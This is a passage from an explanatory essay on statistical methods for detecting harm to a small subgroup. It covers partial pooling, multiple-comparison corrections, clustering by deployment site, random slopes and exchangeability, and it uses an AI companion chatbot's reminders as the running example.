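Pooling did much better than separate estimation for whichever subgroup happened to look worst. The separate estimate for that subgroup was too pessimistic by 0.29 on the log scale, which makes the hazard ratio about a third too high, and its interval contained the true value in 81% of trials. With pooling, the average error ranged from 0.08 too optimistic to 0.11 too pessimistic, and the interval contained the true value in 89% to 93% of trials. An analyst who scans all the subgroups and focuses on the worst one should therefore prefer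 the pooled result. The case for pooling is weaker for a group chosen in advance, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did with isolated users.

Wolbers and colleagues got similar results for a continuous outcome, with 500 patients and 15 subgroups. Separate estimates picked out the worst-off subgroup in 70% of trials, one-way models in 77% to 79% and global models in 89% to 90%. Most of the global models' lead came from adjusting for traits that predict the outcome, since one-way models with the same adjustment reached 87% to 89%.

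The better ranking may not carry over to isolated users. The worst-off subgroups in these simulations contained 30% and about 50% of the patients, so their estimates were not among the noisiest. Isolated users make up under 3% of the four-group example and have the noisiest estimate, so pooling moves their estimate the most. If the true effects equal the four separate estimates, the chance that older adults look worse than isolated users rises from 3% without pooling to 6% with it. When all groups are the same size, a simple two-level model does not change the ranking.

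### The multiple-comparisons argument

The Bonferroni correction, the best-known remedy for false alarms from testing many groups, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. It widens the intervals without changing the estimates, which reduces statistical power. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) illustrates this with a programme of home visits and child care for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. Separate 95% intervals excluded zero at seven sites before the correction, but at only five after it.

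They argue that a multilevel model, their term for a model that partially pools, makes such corrections unnecessary. It moves the estimates toward each other, and so shrinks the differences that would have looked significant. For two groups with the same standard error s, they show that

pooled z-score = separate z-score × 1/√(1 + s²/τ²),

where the z-score is the difference between the groups divided by its standard deviation. The last factor equals √w. For two groups as noisy as the isolated users, the separate z-score would have to reach 3.14 before the pooled difference counted as significant.

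Unlike Bonferroni, this correction depends on how much the groups differ in the data. Almost no comparison is significant if they hardly differ, and the correction nearly disappears if they differ a lot. When Gelman and colleagues compared average maths scores across US states, where the true differences are large, the multilevel model gave more confident comparisons than a standard correction. They also used a somewhat looser cutoff, a 95% probability in one direction, which corresponds to a two-sided error rate of 10%.

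They also object to the Type I error rate itself. An intervention rarely has an effect of exactly zero, so they prefer to ask how often an analysis gets the sign of an effect or a difference wrong. A company would make a sign error if it reported that reminders help isolated users when reminders actually harm them.

Gelman and colleagues tested their argument with 1,000 simulations based on Rubin's eight schools. They drew the true effects of coaching from a normal distribution and compared all 28 pairs of schools.

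| Standard deviation of the true effects | Analysis | Significant comparisons | Share of these with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Multilevel | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Multilevel | 3% | 96% |

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the separate analysis found at least one significant difference in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the multilevel model.

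Multiplying the last two columns of the table shows that partial pooling reduces correct claims as well as wrong ones. With the smaller standard deviation, wrong claims fall from 2.6% of all comparisons to less than 0.1%, and correct claims fall from 4.4% to 0.4%. With the larger one, correct claims fall from about 10% to 3%. The simulation by Gelman and colleagues therefore shows a large loss of power compared with uncorrected tests, although they write in their introduction that pooling doesn't reduce power as many traditional methods do. They later acknowledge that pooling gives more reliable comparisons but fewer of them.

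### One harmed group among many

The simulation also favours the multilevel model because the true effects come from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. It therefore has no outlier like a single school that coaching harms while helping all the others, which is the kind of outlier behind the concern about reminders.

Suppose reminders raise wellbeing by 0.10 in every group except one, where they lower it by 0.15. Each group's own estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and the model uses the average and standard deviation of the true effects. The table shows how the harmed group's results change as the number of groups grows.

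| Analysis | τ | Average estimate for the harmed group | Estimate has the wrong sign | Detection of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | – | −0.15 | 7% | 32% |
| Pooled, 4 groups | 0.125 | −0.08 | 10% | 11% |
| Pooled, 8 groups | 0.088 | −0.03 | 27% | 1% |
| Pooled, 20 groups | 0.056 | +0.03 | 90% | below 0.1% |

Adding groups that benefit makes it harder to detect the harm to the one group that doesn't. One outlier among 20 groups adds little to the overall spread, so τ is small and the model pools strongly. The outlier also pulls the average down less. With 20 groups, the pooled estimate shows a gain for the harmed group in nine out of ten trials.

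The typical error across all 20 groups still falls by half. It falls from 0.10 to 0.03 for the 19 groups that benefit, but rises from 0.10 to 0.18 for the harmed group.

With 20 groups, the model rarely wrongly indicates a clear benefit for the harmed group, whose interval lies entirely above zero in only 0.3% of trials. Usually the company would see a small positive estimate and an interval that includes zero. A group that reminders help slightly would produce much the same result, so the company would have no reason to investigate.

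In the simulated drug trials, Wolbers and colleagues found only a modest difference between the horseshoe prior and a normal prior, although the horseshoe should suit such an outlier better. Global models with the horseshoe identified the unhelped subgroup in 65% of trials, against 62% with a normal prior, and coverage for that subgroup was still only 73% to 81%.

### Too few groups to learn how much to pool

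The data may not prevent these mistakes. If one group reacts differently, the model should estimate a larger τ and pool less. Freidlin and Korn (2013) tested whether this happens in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* by simulating phase II cancer trials, which are early trials that screen drugs for signs of activity. They found that the hierarchical model (another name for a partial pooling model) did not work well, because the outcomes seemed to contain too little information to show whether pooling was appropriate.

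They suggest that simply combining the data may still be useful when there is a strong scientific reason to expect similar effects in all the subgroups. On this view, the case for pooling has to come from knowledge about the treatment, because the trial is too small to show that the effects are similar.

In *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, Chu and Yuan (2018) describe this as a problem for trials with ten or fewer subgroups. In their simulations, with four cancers and up to 30 patients for each, a standard hierarchical model raised the false positive rate from the intended 10% to over 50%. That exceeds the 33.9% that Zhou and Ji found with strong pooling, partly because Chu and Yuan allowed more false positives to begin with.

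Chu and Yuan attribute the problem to the small number of subgroups, which adding patients doesn't fix, as in the four-group example. Extra users can still make τ matter less. With 40,000 isolated users instead of 400, the weight on their own estimate would be 0.98 even with τ at 0.08. The problem is worst when groups are both few and small, which is also when a company has most reason to pool.

### Why pooling cannot add power for free

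When pooling raises power, it usually raises the false positive rate too. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) prove in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that under certain conditions no method of borrowing information can avoid this.

The proof covers a trial that borrows from data collected earlier. Because those data are already fixed, any borrowing method amounts to a rule for which results of the new trial count as positive. For many common designs, there is a known rule with the highest possible power for a given Type I error rate, called the uniformly most powerful test. A borrowing method held to the same error rate can at best equal that test's power, even if it borrows less when the old and new data disagree.

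A trial of a cancer drug in 40 children, where a response rate of 20% would be uninteresting, illustrates the result. Analysed alone, the trial needs at least 13 responses to be positive, which gives a Type I error rate of 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the same drug. With a hierarchical model that borrows from the adult data, 12 responses among the children are enough to give a 95% probability that the drug works. If the true response rate in children is 35%, this lower threshold raises power from 69% to 79%, but it also raises the Type I error rate to 8.8%. The analyst can bring the error rate back below 5% by requiring a 97% probability, but the trial then needs 13 responses again and power returns to 69%.

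A company that analyses one trial of reminders gets every group's results at once, so the other groups' data are not fixed in advance. A similar limit still applies if no user belongs to two groups and the company wants a false alarm rate of at most 2.5% for isolated users, whatever reminders do to everyone else. For any given effects on general adults, students and older adults, reminders might do nothing to isolated users or might lower their wellbeing by 0.15. The other groups' results are equally likely in either case, so only the isolated users' own data can help tell the two cases apart. The best possible test uses those data alone and has 32% power. To do better, the company has to rule out some possibilities beforehand, for example by assuming that isolated users react much like everyone else.

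The company could detect the harm as often with the pooled analysis as with the separate test by lowering its cutoff. With μ at 0.061 and τ at 0.08, reporting harm whenever the pooled probability of harm exceeds 74% detects the harm in 32% of trials and produces false alarms in 2.5%. This rule is equivalent to the separate test, since both report harm whenever the isolated users' own estimate is below −0.196.

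Stricter cutoffs also make real benefits easier to miss. Zhou and Ji also tightened their cutoffs until the chance of any false positive was at most 5% in all six scenarios. When the drug worked in only one of the four cancers, power for that cancer fell from 27% without pooling to 17% with moderate pooling and 4% with strong pooling. When it worked in all four, moderate pooling still raised power from about 26% to 40%. That gain was possible because the 5% limit applied to the four cancers together, so when the drug worked in three, the error rate for the fourth could rise from about 1% to 5%.

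Kopp‐Schneider and colleagues think that researchers who trust the outside data should still borrow from it and give up strict control of Type I errors, because borrowing then makes the final decision more likely to be right. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration permits such designs and encourages companies to discuss them with its reviewers early.

The team planning the analysis of Tigris, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, accepts this trade-off in *Bayesian methods*. They explain that a prior based on an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, will increase the power to find a benefit, but if the treatment does nothing, the analysis will have more than a 5% chance of reporting a benefit. A stricter cutoff would cancel the gain in power. When a company looks for harm from an intervention that helps on average, partial pooling has the opposite effect, reducing both false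 alarms and the power to detect harm.

That can be a bad trade even when the model's assumptions are exactly right. Suppose a company could study 10,000 groups, each as small as the group of isolated users, and the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Reminders would harm about 2,200 of these groups. Separate tests would report harm in about 220 groups, and about 40 of those reports would be wrong. The pooled analysis with its usual cutoff would report harm in about one group. Both analyses would rank the groups in the same order, so the difference comes entirely from how strong the evidence must be before the company reports harm.

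## When users are grouped by deployment site

The error rates so far assume that users' outcomes are independent. But many people reach an AI system through a deployment site, such as a school, clinic, company or app, and the users at each site form a cluster. Standard errors that ignore clustering can be several times too small, and partial pooling across subgroups doesn't correct them.

### Randomising users or whole sites

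Suppose 20 schools give their pupils a companion chatbot, and 200 pupils at each school join a trial of reminders. The company can randomise pupils, so that every school has some who get reminders and some who don't. Or it can randomise schools, so that all pupils at ten schools get reminders and none at the other ten do. Statisticians call the second design a cluster-randomised trial.

Randomising pupils gives a much more precise estimate of the average effect. If one school has a bad year, scores fall for pupils with and without reminders, so comparing pupils within the school removes the effect of the bad year. *Parallel Group- or Cluster-Randomized Trials*, from the US National Institutes of Health, recommends randomising individuals when each can receive the intervention separately and participants won't interact afterwards.

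Software can show a reminder to one account and not to the next, so the company can often randomise users. This works less well if pupils tell each other what the chatbot said, and it is impossible if the intervention affects the whole school, such as a crisis message that comes with a new school counsellor. In those cases the company has to randomise schools.

### How much information clustered users provide

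The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how similar users at the same site are. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between sites:

ρ = b² / (b² + σ²),

where b² is the variance between sites and σ² is the variance between users at the same site. The average of m users at one site has a variance of b² + σ²/m. If the same users were independent, it would be (b² + σ²)/m. Dividing the first by the second gives the design effect:

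design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Randomising whole sites of m users multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 200 pupils per school and ρ at 0.05, this factor is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 4,000 pupils therefore provide as much information about the average effect as 4,000 / 10.95, or about 365, independent users.

With whole schools randomised, the standard error of the average effect rises from 0.032 to 0.105. The chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.075 falls from 66% in the first invented trial, which had 4,000 independent users, to about 10%. An analyst who ignored the schools would still use the standard error of 0.032, and would report a significant effect in 55% of trials if reminders did nothing.

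Even a small correlation within sites can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the sites are large. According to NIH, ρ is usually between 0.01 and 0.05 in public health and medicine, and tends to be higher in smaller groups. The simulations in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* used 0.15 for families of five and 0.01 for hospitals with 100 patients each. The design effects are 1.6 for the families and 1.99 for the hospitals, so clustering loses more information in the hospitals, even though their correlation is 15 times smaller. For an app with 10,000 users and the same ρ of 0.01, the design effect would be 101.

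Recruiting more pupils at the same schools soon adds little precision. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent users approaches the number of sites divided by ρ, which is 20 / 0.05 = 400. A trial with a million pupils at these 20 schools would estimate the average effect no more precisely than a trial with 400 independent users.

### Comparing subgroups at the same site

Clustering is less of a problem for comparisons between subgroups. A bad year at a school lowers the scores of both isolated pupils and other pupils, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the effect. However, the gap between the two groups may differ from school to school. For example, one school may have a lunch club that helps isolated pupils, while another has a bullying problem.

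Suppose that each arm has J schools with m pupils each, and that half the pupils at every school are isolated. Let ω² (omega squared) be the variance of the true gap between schools in the same arm. The variance of the interaction, which is the difference in treatment effect between the subgroups, then follows in three steps:

1. Each subgroup has m/2 pupils per school, so chance adds σ²/(m/2) + σ²/(m/2) = 4σ²/m to the variance of one school's observed gap. The total is ω² + 4σ²/m.
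2. Averaging the gap over the J schools in one arm divides this by J.
3. Subtracting one arm's average gap from the other's doubles it.

variance of the interaction = (2/J)(ω² + 4σ²/m).

The formula no longer contains b², the variance between schools, but it still contains ω². Adding more schools reduces both terms in the brackets, while adding more pupils per school reduces only the second.

Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Subgroup Analysis in Multi Level Hierarchical Cluster Randomized Trials*, derived an equivalent result for a trial of HIV education in Bahamian schools. If the gap varies too much between schools, given how many schools are in the trial, their formula for the number of pupils has no solution, and the trial can't reach its target power however many pupils each school recruits.

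If ω² is zero and every site has the same share of each subgroup, ρ has no effect on the power of the interaction test, as Yang, Diniz and colleagues (2025) proved in *Intra-Class Correlation Coefficient Ignorable Clustered Randomized Trials for Detecting Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*. In their simulations, raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.95 made no difference, and a trial could reach any power by recruiting more people at the same sites.

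They applied this to RECODE, a trial of care for chronic lung disease in 40 general practices with about 27 patients each. They calculated that the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.18 between patients with mild and severe breathlessness, on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 0.49. But their model leaves out ω². If the gap between the two groups varied between practices with a standard deviation of 0.20, the variance of the estimate would double, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to 0.25.

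Isolated pupils are usually a minority. If they make up a share p of each school, the noise term 4σ²/m becomes σ²/(mp(1 − p)). The next table gives the power to detect the difference of −0.25 from the first invented trial, with 10% of pupils isolated and σ² = 0.95.

| Schools × pupils per school | Total pupils | Power if the gap is the same at every school (ω = 0) | Power if it varies (ω = 0.20) |
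|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 200 | 4,000 | 63% | 41% |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 68% | 65% |
| 60 × 200 | 12,000 | 99% | 88% |
| 20 × 2,000 | 40,000 | over 99% | 70% |

If the gap varies between schools, 12,000 pupils at 60 schools are more useful than 40,000 pupils at 20 schools. Randomising pupils within schools would avoid most of the loss of precision from this variation, because pupils with and without reminders would share their school's usual gap. The remaining loss would come only from differences between schools in how reminders change the gap.

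The cancellation also weakens if isolated pupils are concentrated in certain schools, because the comparison is then partly between schools. Ryan Baumann, Taljaard and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial on conducting sample size and power calculations*, give a formula that includes the intraclass correlations of both the trait and the outcome. With 200 pupils per school and ρ at 0.05, the formula gives the interaction a design effect of about 0.95 if the trait's correlation is zero and 1.8 if it is 0.5. If the trait is the same for everyone at a school, such as living in a rural area, the design effect is again the full 10.95. Like Yang and colleagues' model, theirs sets ω² to zero.

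### What happens when the model leaves out ω²

Analysts usually handle clustered data with a mixed model. The simplest kind has a random intercept, a term that lets the average outcome differ from site to site. This model includes b² but sets ω² to zero. Adding a random slope for the subgroup also lets the gap between subgroups differ from site to site.

Hyun, Idu and colleagues (2026), in *Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects*, tested what happens without the random slope. They simulated cluster-randomised trials with continuous, count and yes/no outcomes in seven scenarios, running 1,000 trials for each setting. In six scenarios the treatment effect was the same in every subgroup, so a correct test would report a difference in 5% of trials.

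They compared the two mixed models with generalised estimating equations (GEE), which take their standard errors from the observed variation between sites. The ranges below cover all three outcomes and the different numbers and sizes of sites.

| Scenario | Sites | Random intercept only | With random slopes | GEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap varies substantially between sites | 50 or 100 | 18–47% | 5–7% | 5–9% |
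| Gap varies slightly | 50 or 100 | 5–9% | 4–6% | 4–8% |
| Gap varies substantially, few sites | 12 | 14–45% | 3–7% | 7–12% |
| Gap does not vary | 12 or 50 | 4–6% | 3–5% | 6–8% |
| Gap varies more in the control arm | 12 or 50 | 21–52% | 4–7% | 6–14% |

In the first scenario, the random-intercept model produced a false difference in up to 47.2% of trials. The highest rate was 51.8%, in the scenario where the sites' random effects varied more in the control arm. Adding random slopes brought the rates close to 5% in almost all cases, even in that scenario, where the random-slope model was also slightly wrong.

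A sixth scenario had three subgroups and no variation in the gap. Both mixed models reported somewhat fewer false differences there than with two subgroups. The seventh had a real difference between subgroups but no variation in the gap, and the random-slope model detected it less often than the simpler model did. In the invented trial with 20 schools of 200 pupils, an unnecessary random slope would reduce power by about five percentage points, from 68% to 63%.

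The formula for the interaction's variance explains the false alarms. For the continuous outcome in the first scenario, the random effects of the two subgroups had variances of 0.2 and 0.1 and a covariance of 0.13. The variance of the gap was therefore

ω² = 0.2 + 0.1 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.04.

With σ² at 0.64, 25 sites per arm and 100 people per site, the true variance of the interaction is

(2/25)(0.04 + 4 × 0.64/100) = (2/25)(0.04 + 0.0256) = 0.0052.

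The square root is 0.072, which matches the spread of the estimates in the simulation. Without the random slope, the model leaves out the 0.04 and gives a standard error of only 0.045. An estimate then counts as significant once it is just 1.96 × 0.045 / 0.072 = 1.22 true standard errors from zero, which happens by chance in about 22% of trials, close to the 21.8% Hyun and colleagues found. The formula is less accurate when the gap varies only slightly. It predicts about 7%, while the simulations gave 9.2% with 50 sites and 8.5% with 100.

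J appears in both the true variance and the wrong one, so it cancels in their ratio. Recruiting more sites therefore doesn't reduce false alarms, and the simulated rate was still 20.8% with 100 sites. Recruiting more people at each site makes false alarms more common, because the part of the variance the model includes shrinks while the part it omits stays the same. With 1,000 people per site instead of 100, the false alarm rate would be about 63%. This is a particular danger for AI companies, which may have few deployment sites but very many users at each.

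Other fields have had the same problem. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable*, examined 30 interactions between a trait of individuals and a trait of their country, using survey data from 28 European countries. Adding the random slope reduced the ratio of the estimate to its standard error by 42% on average. That reduction would turn a clearly significant ratio of 3.0 into 1.7, which is not significant.

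They point out that leaving out the slope amounts to assuming that the country's trait explains all the variation in the gap. For the schools, that would mean only reminders make the gap wider at one school than at another. In their simulations, the false alarms persisted even when the country's trait explained 95% of the variation, and even when standard statistical checks favoured dropping the slope. Of 28 studies of such interactions in one sociology journal, 17 used models with no random slopes.

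The same problem can also affect estimates of an overall effect. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) tested methods for estimating such an effect when sites switch to an intervention at different times. The simplest mixed models often gave false positive rates above 20–30%. The only mixed model that stayed close to 5% had random slopes both for sites and for the sets of sites that switched together.

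### A real trial with 12 clinics

Hyun and colleagues began their study because of an odd result in PROUD, a US trial of nurse-led care for people with opioid use disorder. The trial included 12 primary care clinics in six health systems. In each system, one clinic offered the new care and the other continued as usual. A planned analysis tested whether the effect on days of emergency, urgent or hospital care differed between men and women. The two estimated effects were almost the same and both were very uncertain, yet the difference between them was statistically significant.

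The reanalysis shows how much the results depend on the random slope, though it doesn't exactly reproduce the original analysis. The difference between the effects for men and women is on a logarithmic scale, where zero means the effects are the same.

| Model | Difference between men and women | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random intercept only | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| With random slope for sex | +0.21 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
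| GEE | +0.02 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Adding the random slope made the standard error 11 times larger and reversed the sign of the estimate. With the simpler model, the trial's managers might have concluded that the care worked differently for men and women, even though the data provided little evidence about this.

The effects for men and women could still differ despite the p-value of 0.64. With a standard error of 0.45, the ratio between them could plausibly be anywhere from about a half to three. Hyun and colleagues offer reasons why the three estimates differ. The clinics had between 12 and 434 patients, the share of women ranged from 37% to 72%, and the mixed models give more weight to each patient in a small clinic than GEE does.

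### Few sites and singular fits

A random slope requires an estimate of ω², and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of sites, not the number of users. With few sites the estimate is unreliable, so the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors is too low. For 20 sites of equal size, the correct cutoff is about 2.10, which the power table for the schools uses. For 12 sites it is 2.23, and using 1.96 would produce false alarms in about 8% of trials even if the model were right.

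NIH notes that some authors consider four sites per arm the absolute minimum, but warns that such a trial may have very little power. It says trials often need 8 to 12 sites per arm when ρ is between 0.01 and 0.05. That advice is for average effects, and a trial designed to detect a difference between subgroups will usually need more sites.

Small-sample corrections raise the cutoff or widen the interval to allow for the number of sites. Some, such as the Satterthwaite correction, use a formula. Another, the parametric bootstrap, simulates new data from the fitted model many times to see how much the estimate varies. GEE needs a correction too, because its false alarm rate rises when there are fewer than about 40 sites. Even with a correction, it gave false alarms in up to 13.5% of the 12-site trials that Hyun and colleagues simulated.

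The good results for random slopes with 12 sites are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hyun and colleagues tried several corrections for the mixed models and reported the one that came closest to 5% in each setting. The best correction depended on the type of outcome and on whether the gap really varied, which an analyst with one trial doesn't know. Hyun and colleagues advise running both mixed models with their recommended corrections and reporting the random-slope result if the two differ much.

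Singular fits are another common problem. A fit is singular when the software estimates a variance as exactly zero or can't separate one random effect from another. Chance alone can make sites look more alike than they are, just as it led one method to estimate τ as zero in the four-group example. Up to 40% of the random-slope fits were singular when the gap varied only slightly, even with 50 sites. The share reached 57% with 12 sites and no variation in the gap.

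An analyst who gets a singular fit might drop the random slope and refit the simpler model. Hyun and colleagues recommend this when the random effects are small, and with 50 or 100 sites it gave false alarm rates of 4% to 7%. With few sites, though, an estimate of zero variation is weak evidence that the gap is constant. When the gap varied substantially across 12 sites of unequal size, dropping the slope raised the false alarm rate for yes/no outcomes from 7% to 14%.

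For the same reason, NIH advises against using a significance test to decide whether to drop a variance between sites. With few sites, it is safer to keep the random slope, give ω a prior and try several priors, as with τ.

### When a site reports only its share of isolated users

All these methods require data on which users are isolated. For privacy reasons, a school might give the company only its average wellbeing score and the percentage of its pupils who are isolated. The company could then check whether reminders had worse results at schools with more isolated pupils, but this is a far weaker analysis.

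Suppose the share of isolated pupils averages 10% across the 20 schools, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The standard error of the difference between isolated and other pupils would be about 2.1, compared with 0.10 from individual data if the gap doesn't vary between schools. The true difference is 0.25, so the trial would have almost no chance of detecting it. The standard error is so large because schools differ too little in their share of isolated pupils and because the variance between schools no longer cancels.

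The ENSPIRE trial promoted COVID-19 boosters to staff at 40 US care homes. Its researchers could get vaccination rates for each home but lacked complete data on the staff's race and ethnicity. In *Considerations for Subgroup Analyses in Cluster-Randomized Trials Based on Aggregated Individual-Level Predictors*, Williamson, Coley and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated what they would lose by using each home's share of Black staff instead of individual records.

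The study simulated 1,000 trials for each combination of settings, with 30, 40 or 80 homes of 100 staff. In the trials with a real difference, the campaign's effect on vaccination was 15 percentage points larger for Black staff than for others. Analyses of individual data detected this difference reliably and controlled false positives. Analyses of site data had low power even with 80 homes and tended to produce more false positives. They did worst when they used the exact share of Black staff rather than a simple indicator of whether that share was above half.

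Site data can also mislead however large the trial is. If schools with many isolated pupils also have fewer counsellors, reminders might do worse there because of the shortage. The company would then see worse results where more pupils are isolated, even if isolation didn't change how reminders affected any pupil.

Instead of sharing individual records, each school could report two average scores, one for isolated pupils and one for the others, with the number of pupils in each group. The gap between those averages at each school is all that the interaction's variance formula requires. Schools with only a few isolated pupils might still refuse, since an average of three scores reveals a lot about each pupil.

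### Why partial pooling does not correct for clustering

Partial pooling and mixed models both use random effects, but τ describes variation between subgroups, while b and ω describe variation between sites. A model with one kind of random effect therefore doesn't account for the other kind of variation, and adding subgroups to it provides no information about the sites.

Suppose again that the company randomises 20 schools and that reminders do nothing. The ten schools with reminders might have happier pupils by chance. Isolated pupils and others would then both appear to benefit, because they attend the same schools. A partially pooled analysis that ignores the schools would treat the two apparent benefits as separate evidence. If it estimated τ as zero, it would give both groups the same average effect with a standard error of 0.032 and report a benefit or harm to everybody in 55% of trials.

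Ignoring ω² causes a different error. If the gap between isolated and other pupils happens to be wider at the schools with reminders, the analysis will count the extra gap as a difference in the treatment effect. It may then overestimate τ and pool too little.

Correcting each group's standard error before pooling is not enough either. With ρ at 0.05 and no variation in the gap, the standard error for isolated pupils rises from 0.10 to 0.14. It rises more for the other pupils, from 0.033 to 0.105, because each school has 180 of them and only 20 isolated pupils. With τ at 0.08, the weight on each group's own estimate falls from 0.39 to 0.25 for isolated pupils and from 0.85 to 0.37 for the others.

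These errors are also strongly correlated (about 0.7), since a good or bad year at a school affects both groups. The basic two-level model treats them as independent, so it overestimates by about 70% how far apart chance alone would push the two estimates. A real difference then looks more like noise, so the model tends to underestimate τ and pull the isolated pupils' result too far toward everyone else's.

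The solution is to put both kinds of variation into one model. For pupil j in subgroup k at school i,

yᵢⱼ = αₖ + uᵢ + vᵢxᵢⱼ + Tᵢθₖ + eᵢⱼ.

Here αₖ is the subgroup's average score without reminders, xᵢⱼ is 1 for isolated pupils and 0 for others, Tᵢ is 1 if the school has reminders, and eᵢⱼ is the individual noise. The random intercept uᵢ has variance b² and the random slope vᵢ has variance ω². The treatment effects θₖ have the same prior as in the two-level model. If the company randomises pupils within schools, the model also needs a term that lets the treatment effect vary between schools. The analyst then has to decide whether the schools are similar enough to pool those effects.

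Even this model can give misleading intervals if its assumptions are wrong. *Calibrated Bayes Analysis of Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Liu, Warren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that combines the Bayesian results with a bootstrap of whole sites. The analyst repeatedly draws a new set of sites from the original ones, keeping all the users at each site together, and measures how much the estimate changes. Intervals based on this variation should contain the true value at about their stated rate, even if the model is somewhat wrong.

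Liu and colleagues also warn that the average effect can mean two things when sites differ in size. Suppose reminders raise wellbeing by 0.10 at nine clinics with 100 users each and lower it by 0.05 at an app with 9,100 users. The average over the ten sites is +0.085, but the average over the 10,000 users is −0.037. If effects depend on the size of the site, the treatment coefficient in a standard mixed model generally doesn't equal either average. A company that wants to know the average effect of reminders on its users should therefore calculate the average over users from the fitted model.

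## Exchangeability, and how sites and developers break it

A model with random effects for both subgroups and sites still draws all the subgroup effects from one distribution. That makes sense only if the effects are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before the trial shows which groups will respond better or worse. But a company often knows things about its deployment sites and developers that do show this. Pooling then pulls some estimates in the wrong direction, and the company can often predict which direction.

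### What exchangeability means

Formally, the true effects θ₁, …, θ_K are exchangeable if their joint prior distribution is the same for every reordering π of the labels:

p(θ₁, …, θ_K) = p(θ_π(1), …, θ_π(K)).

If two groups are exchangeable, a gain of 0.10 for students and a loss of 0.05 for older adults is as probable as a loss of 0.05 for students and a gain of 0.10 for older adults.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a practical test for exchangeability in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies. Values are exchangeable if seeing them without their labels wouldn't help anyone guess which label belongs to which value. The reminder example probably fails this test. Given the effects +0.12, +0.10, +0.06 and −0.15, anyone who had read Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would guess that −0.15 is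 the effect for isolated users.

Exchangeable effects don't have to be equal. If a company expected reminders to have very different effects in 20 towns but had no idea which towns would do well, the effects would be exchangeable, with a large τ. Wolbers and colleagues make a similar point about the horseshoe prior, where exchangeability means not knowing which few subgroups respond differently and doesn't require the differences to be of similar size.

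Exchangeable effects don't have to be independent either, and partial pooling needs them not to be. If they were independent, the students' results would reveal nothing about isolated users. In the two-level model, the groups inform one another because they share an unknown average μ and an unknown τ. If the analyst's uncertainty about μ has a standard deviation of 0.10 before the trial and τ is 0.08, the prior correlation between any two groups' effects is

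0.10² / (0.10² + 0.08²) = 0.61.

This correlation describes what the analyst knows. It doesn't mean that students influence isolated users.

The link between exchangeability and the two-level model comes from a theorem Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s. If a sequence of yes/no events is exchangeable and could go on forever, it behaves as if each event were an independent draw with the same unknown probability. Others extended the theorem to quantities such as treatment effects, where the unknown is a whole distribution. In 1972 Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith used exchangeability to justify giving regression coefficients a common prior with unknown parameters, which is what the second line of the two-level model does.

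The theorem does not imply that the common distribution is normal. Suppose a company knows that reminders harm exactly one of four groups but doesn't know which one. The effects are exchangeable, but a normal distribution describes them badly. A prior with heavier tails may fit better.

### Differences that the analyst expects

According to the FDA, exchangeability may be reasonable for subgroups if there are "no a priori expectations regarding effect modification by the subgroup factor", meaning that nobody expects the trait to change the treatment effect. The FDA's counterexample is a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule. Doctors expect the drug to work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule, so the two possible orderings of the subgroup effects are not equally likely.

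The FDA also suggests a way to keep some of the benefit of pooling. The analyst puts the known effect modifiers into the model and treats only what remains as exchangeable:

θₖ = μ + βxₖ + uₖ, uₖ ~ N(0, τ²).

Here xₖ is 1 for isolated users and 0 for everyone else, β is the shift due to isolation, and uₖ is the remainder. In the four-group example, only one group has xₖ = 1, so the result depends heavily on the prior for β. In the table, τ stays at 0.08.

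| Assumption about isolated users | Estimated effect | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable with the other groups (β = 0) | −0.02 | 62% |
| Isolation may matter in either direction (β ~ N(0, 0.10²)) | −0.07 | 79% |
| Isolation probably lowers the effect (β ~ N(−0.10, 0.10²)) | −0.10 | 89% |
| Any shift is equally likely (flat prior for β) | −0.15 | 93% |

If harm to isolated users is a serious possibility before seeing the data, the estimate in the first row is biased toward benefit. The last row is the same as the separate estimate, because a group with a unique trait has no other group to borrow information from. A trial that recruited isolated students, isolated older adults and isolated office workers as three groups could pool them with one another, since all three would share β.

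The third row is only as reliable as the prediction behind it. The studies that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo rely on did not compare how reminders affect isolated people with how they affect others, so a sceptic could reasonably prefer the second row. The FDA describes a similar method, an assumed bias parameter, for cases with reliable evidence, or at least a suspicion, of a systematic difference.

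Sites can also differ simply because they have different users. Suppose reminders raise wellbeing by 0.10 for most people and lower it by 0.15 for isolated people, wherever they are. At a site where 10% of users are isolated, the average effect is +0.075. At a support service where 60% are isolated, it is

0.6 × (−0.15) + 0.4 × 0.10 = −0.05.

A model that treats the two sites as exchangeable will pull the support service's estimate up toward the others, even though the company could have predicted the difference from the sites' user records. The FDA discusses the same situation for a trial that mixes two populations already studied separately. The analyst can average the two earlier results, weighted by each population's share of the new trial, and use that average as the prior expectation.

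### A children's app among office tools

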